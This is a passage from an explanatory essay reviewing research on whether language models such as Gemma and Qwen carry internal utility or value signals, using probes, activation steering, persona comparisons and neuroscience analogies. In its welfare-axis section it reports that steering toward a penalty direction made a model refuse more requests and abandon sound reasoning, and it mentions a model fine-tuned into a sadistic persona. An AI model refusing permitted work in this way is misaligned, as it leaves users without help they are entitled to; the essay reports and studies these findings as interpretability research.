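The order of events also resembles the one Padoa-Schioppa proposed for the monkey OFC, in which the brain represents the values of the juices on offer before it represents the chosen juice. Steering the words of the tasks worked best in layers 17 to 26. In a separate experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of the message, and pasted them into the original run. This often reversed the choice, but mainly when they copied layers 27 to 34. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the tasks first and choose one later, though the researchers call the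 evidence tentative.

### What steering leaves open

To test whether Gemma's choices depend on this direction, Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations. 98–99% of choices stayed the same, compared with only 75–96% when they deleted a random direction. Their simplest explanation is that the choice draws on many other directions, so the model can do without this one. They also suggest that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but this fits poorly with the effect of the random deletions.

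Practised rats could also choose without their lateral OFC, and a realist could reply that another part of the brain held the values. In a language model, researchers can look for the replacement. Gilg and colleagues removed the direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes did almost as well on familiar topics but collapsed on unseen ones. Without the direction, the model's choices may therefore depend on a collection of narrower signals, or on a general one that a linear probe can't detect.

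Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each word through only some of its components, which is known to weaken steering. The result is still a further reason for caution, because it shows that a probe can read utilities very accurately from activations that no one has shown to control the choice.

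The clean interventions also don't remove the circularity of the brain experiments, because the probe is trained to predict a utility constructed from choices. If the Thurstone model misdescribes Gemma's choices, for example because the noise in two options is not independent, the probe would learn to reproduce the error. Access to the inside of a system helps to test whether a direction causes choices, but the case for calling that direction utility still rests on the same choices.

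### Whose utility is it?

A language model's choices depend heavily on the character, or persona, it is playing. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate sets of utilities to Gemma's default assistant and to six personas, including a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a slacker and a cruel man. The cruel man's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so the two tended slightly to prefer opposite tasks.

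The researchers then asked whether the personas share a scale. If a probe trained on the assistant could predict only the assistant's preferences, its predictions for the cruel man should also correlate with his utilities at about −0.15. The actual correlation was +0.24. The same pattern held for all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona. Steering with the assistant's direction also moved each persona's choices, from about 5% to 95% on average.

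These results suggest that the personas partly share a scale but place different tasks at the top of it, much as a thirsty monkey and a sated one might use the same cells to give juice different values. But the sharing is limited, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the cruel man's utilities. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one of the six personas and applied it to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to.

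Whether personas share a value signal may also depend on how the persona is created. Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen on further examples until it became sadistic, which built the character into its weights. The predictions of a probe trained on the ordinary assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. In smaller models that other researchers had trained to play particular characters, the ordinary model's probe transferred to some degree.

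A constructivist can explain this easily, because each persona makes choices from which a theorist can construct a utility function. A realist has to say whose utility the signal represents. It may be the persona's. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, who supervised the research, has argued with Pierre Beckmann that if language models have mental states at all, those states belong to the personas. On another view, the signal is the model's record of what a character would prefer, which it uses to write that character's lines, much as an actor playing a miser keeps track of the miser's love of money without sharing it.

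Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, leans towards the second view because models seem to contain explicit representations of the character they are playing, more like a person performing a part than like a human personality, though he admits that this is far from conclusive. Both views make the same prediction about which task a model will choose, because the character's preferences decide what the model does either way. They differ over whether there are any further preferences behind the character. Gilg and colleagues looked for such preferences by checking whether the probes' errors leaned towards the assistant, as they might if the assistant were present behind every persona. The errors leaned about as much towards several other personas.

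### Good, true and going well

Other researchers have found directions that resemble value scales without starting from fitted utilities. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, took inspiration from the neuroscientists' idea of a common currency. They asked Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, to support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. They then computed the direction along which the activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict.

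Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", so it did more than push the model towards one of the two answers. However, the direction was almost identical to the one that separated true from false statements about the order of the alphabet, with a correlation of 0.995. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis, because it combines what is good with what the model agrees is true.

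This is a problem for interpreting the direction as utility. In one example, steering led the model to claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, and to support this by asserting that "i" comes before "h". Preferring a world where that is true would not produce the mistake, but a push towards "yes" would. Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true from false statements, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. The average scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Both directions might measure how far the model endorses what it is processing, and preference would be one kind of endorsement. Frömer and colleagues' results raised a similar possibility about the vmPFC.

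In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model process short stories about each emotion, averaged its activations, and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The main dimension on which these directions differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The team also compared the directions with the model's preferences among 64 activities. But Williams points out that they steered the model only with individual emotions, never along the pleasant–unpleasant dimension. The same directions were also active whether the emotion belonged to the assistant, the user or a character in a story, which makes them weak candidates for the model's own utility.

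Williams also assesses two studies that make more explicit claims about value, using Sripada's distinction between an axiomatic currency, which summarises preferences, and a mechanistic one, which generates them. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers and called these experienced utility. Probes in 12 models predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities.

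On Williams's reading, the answers establish at most an axiomatic currency. The probes weakly support a mechanistic one, because Ren and colleagues did not steer along the directions they found. Their question also assumes that the model can be happy or sad, which may lead it to play a character who can. When they instead asked models to rate each conversation from 1 to 7, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the original measure.

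In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained a small model to move through a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The activations that followed the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions. The researchers call the line between them a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Steering activations towards the penalty made the model doubt its answers, abandon sound steps in its reasoning and refuse more requests. This also worked in models that had never seen the maze, so the axis must have existed before the training.

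Han, Chalmers and Izmailov compare the axis to Levy and Glimcher's common currency, but Williams finds no evidence that the model assigns separate values to its options and compares them. The axis looks more like the critic in Hayden and Niv's actor-critic example, which has one value for the whole situation and none for the individual actions. Williams mentions that the model might compare carrying on with changing course, in which case the axis would represent value in a choice between just two options, but nobody has tested this.

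He considers Gilg and colleagues' steering the strongest evidence so far for something like a mechanistic currency at the moment of decision. It avoids the main weakness of the other two studies, because they measured a quantity for each option and changed choices by changing that quantity. He adds that the deletion result means they have found at most part of the mechanism. That seems right for Gemma, but for Qwen they have not proven that they found even part of it.

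### Systems that have values by design

One way to judge these methods is to try them on a system whose workings are known. A traditional chess program scores each position, for example by counting a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5, and picks the move that leads to the best score. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses a neural network with two outputs. One suggests moves, and the other estimates how likely the player is to win from the current position. Because its designers built in the second output, we know the system computes a value without having to infer it from its games.

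Systems designed to compute value, such as AlphaZero, can serve as positive controls. A researcher could fit utilities to the moves that AlphaZero picks, train a probe on them, and compare the result with the network's own value estimates. If the probe missed a value that is there by design, its failure to find one in a language model would be weak evidence that the model has none. The researcher could also check whether steering along the probe's direction changes the moves by as much as the designed value predicts, and whether deleting that direction disrupts play.

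A negative control would be just as useful, because these methods might find values where there are none. One could train a network to imitate people who follow the priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time and never gives a gamble an overall value. Thurstone utilities would fit many of the network's choices, and a probe could probably predict those utilities. If steering also worked in this network, the steering result in Gemma would be much weaker evidence of a value scale. The control would be imperfect, since the network might learn to approximate the heuristic by computing values.

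Language models come with no such guarantee in either direction. They first learn to predict text, and developers then adjust them to make highly rated responses more likely. Williams notes that in the maze experiment, the reward is outside the model and changes its weights directly, without the model needing to represent it. The finished model is a policy for producing one word after another, so it doesn't need to represent any value when it chooses a word. For the same reason, the scores used to train a model aren't its own utilities, a distinction that Mazeika and colleagues also draw.

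Still, Gilg and colleagues' 6,000 tasks form nearly 18 million pairs, too many for a model to have learned a separate tendency for each. It must compute something about each task that carries over to new pairs. This could be a single score, or several features and a rule for comparing them. A probe that reads each task on its own could succeed in either case, but the small effect of deleting the direction is easier to explain with several features.

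### The five conditions applied to language models

The conditions that a brain signal had to meet can also be applied to a direction in a language model. The evidence is strongest for the condition that the signal follow preference rather than quantity. Probes in both Gemma and Qwen tracked changes in preference when the task stayed the same. However, these experiments varied the subject of a task, not the amount of it. A researcher could ask for 10, 20 or 40 sums and have the model play a character who either loves or hates arithmetic. A value signal should rise with the number of sums for the first character and fall for the second.

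There is partial evidence that one scale covers different kinds of goods. Gemma's probe predicted utilities for topics it had not been trained on, and Gilg and colleagues pooled those predictions across all 14 topics. If the probe had scored every poem too high and every maths problem too low, the correlation would have been lower. But the options were all tasks. A stronger test would train the probe on tasks and apply it to sums of money or to events like those in *Utility Engineering*. If the model is indifferent between a task and a sum of money, the two should get equal scores. A probe could rank the tasks correctly and the sums correctly and still fail this test by scoring one kind too high relative to the other.

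The signal may still represent something other than value. The text encoder makes it less likely that the signal is purely descriptive, and the random direction rules out that any disturbance of this size would change choices. Agreement and attention are harder to exclude. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out every explanation based on how much a task stands out. Frömer and colleagues' experiment, in which people picked the worst option, would be easy to adapt by asking the model to name the task it would least like to do. Raising the signal for a task should make the model name it less often if the signal reflects value, and more often if it reflects attention or fit with the question.

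Changing the signal should change choices as predicted. Steering moved choices in the predicted direction in Gemma but not in Qwen, and the size of the effect still needs testing. Gilg and colleagues expressed the strength of steering as a fraction of the typical size of the activations, but a researcher could use the probe's weights to convert it into units of utility. For example, if the poem and the spreadsheet have average utilities of 1 and 0, raising the spreadsheet's score by 1 should make the model pick each of them half the time, and raising it by 2 should make it pick the spreadsheet 84% of the time. If the model always picked the spreadsheet after a much smaller increase, the intervention would be overriding the choice rather than imitating a better offer, and would resemble the strong current in the monkey OFC more than the weak one.

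The last condition, that the numbers have the structure utility requires, has been tested only on behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries and to their outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two were closer in more capable models. This also held when the model had to estimate the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average over the possible candidates. Because these utilities were all fitted to choices, they don't show that any direction in the activations has the same structure.

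A model's stated valuations also appear to depend on what it is comparing. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They described the ratings with a curve in which feeling is proportional to amount^ρ. When models rated one amount at a time, ρ was below 0.4 in all nine chatbot models. When two of these models rated all the amounts together in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. A gain of £10 rates 1.6 times as high as a gain of £1 when ρ is 0.2, and 9.5 times as high when ρ is 0.98.

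Most of the models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses when rating them one at a time, but this difference largely disappeared when they chose between gambles. Marks and Vollberg found that a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than utilities calculated from the amounts of money. Asking a model how an outcome would feel is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its utility, and experienced utility, which is measured with such questions, may differ from the quantity behind its choices. However, ratings are words the model produces, and Marks and Vollberg did not examine its activations.

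An experiment on the activations could follow Stauffer and colleagues. The Thurstone utilities put the poem halfway between the spreadsheet and the maths problem, so a model that maximises expected utility should be indifferent between the poem and an even chance of the other two. The experimenter can make the gamble real by tossing a coin and assigning the task. If the model is indifferent, the spacing doesn't depend only on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. A probe never trained on gambles should then give the gamble the same score as the poem, and the scores of the three tasks should keep their spacing when a fourth task is added to the menu.
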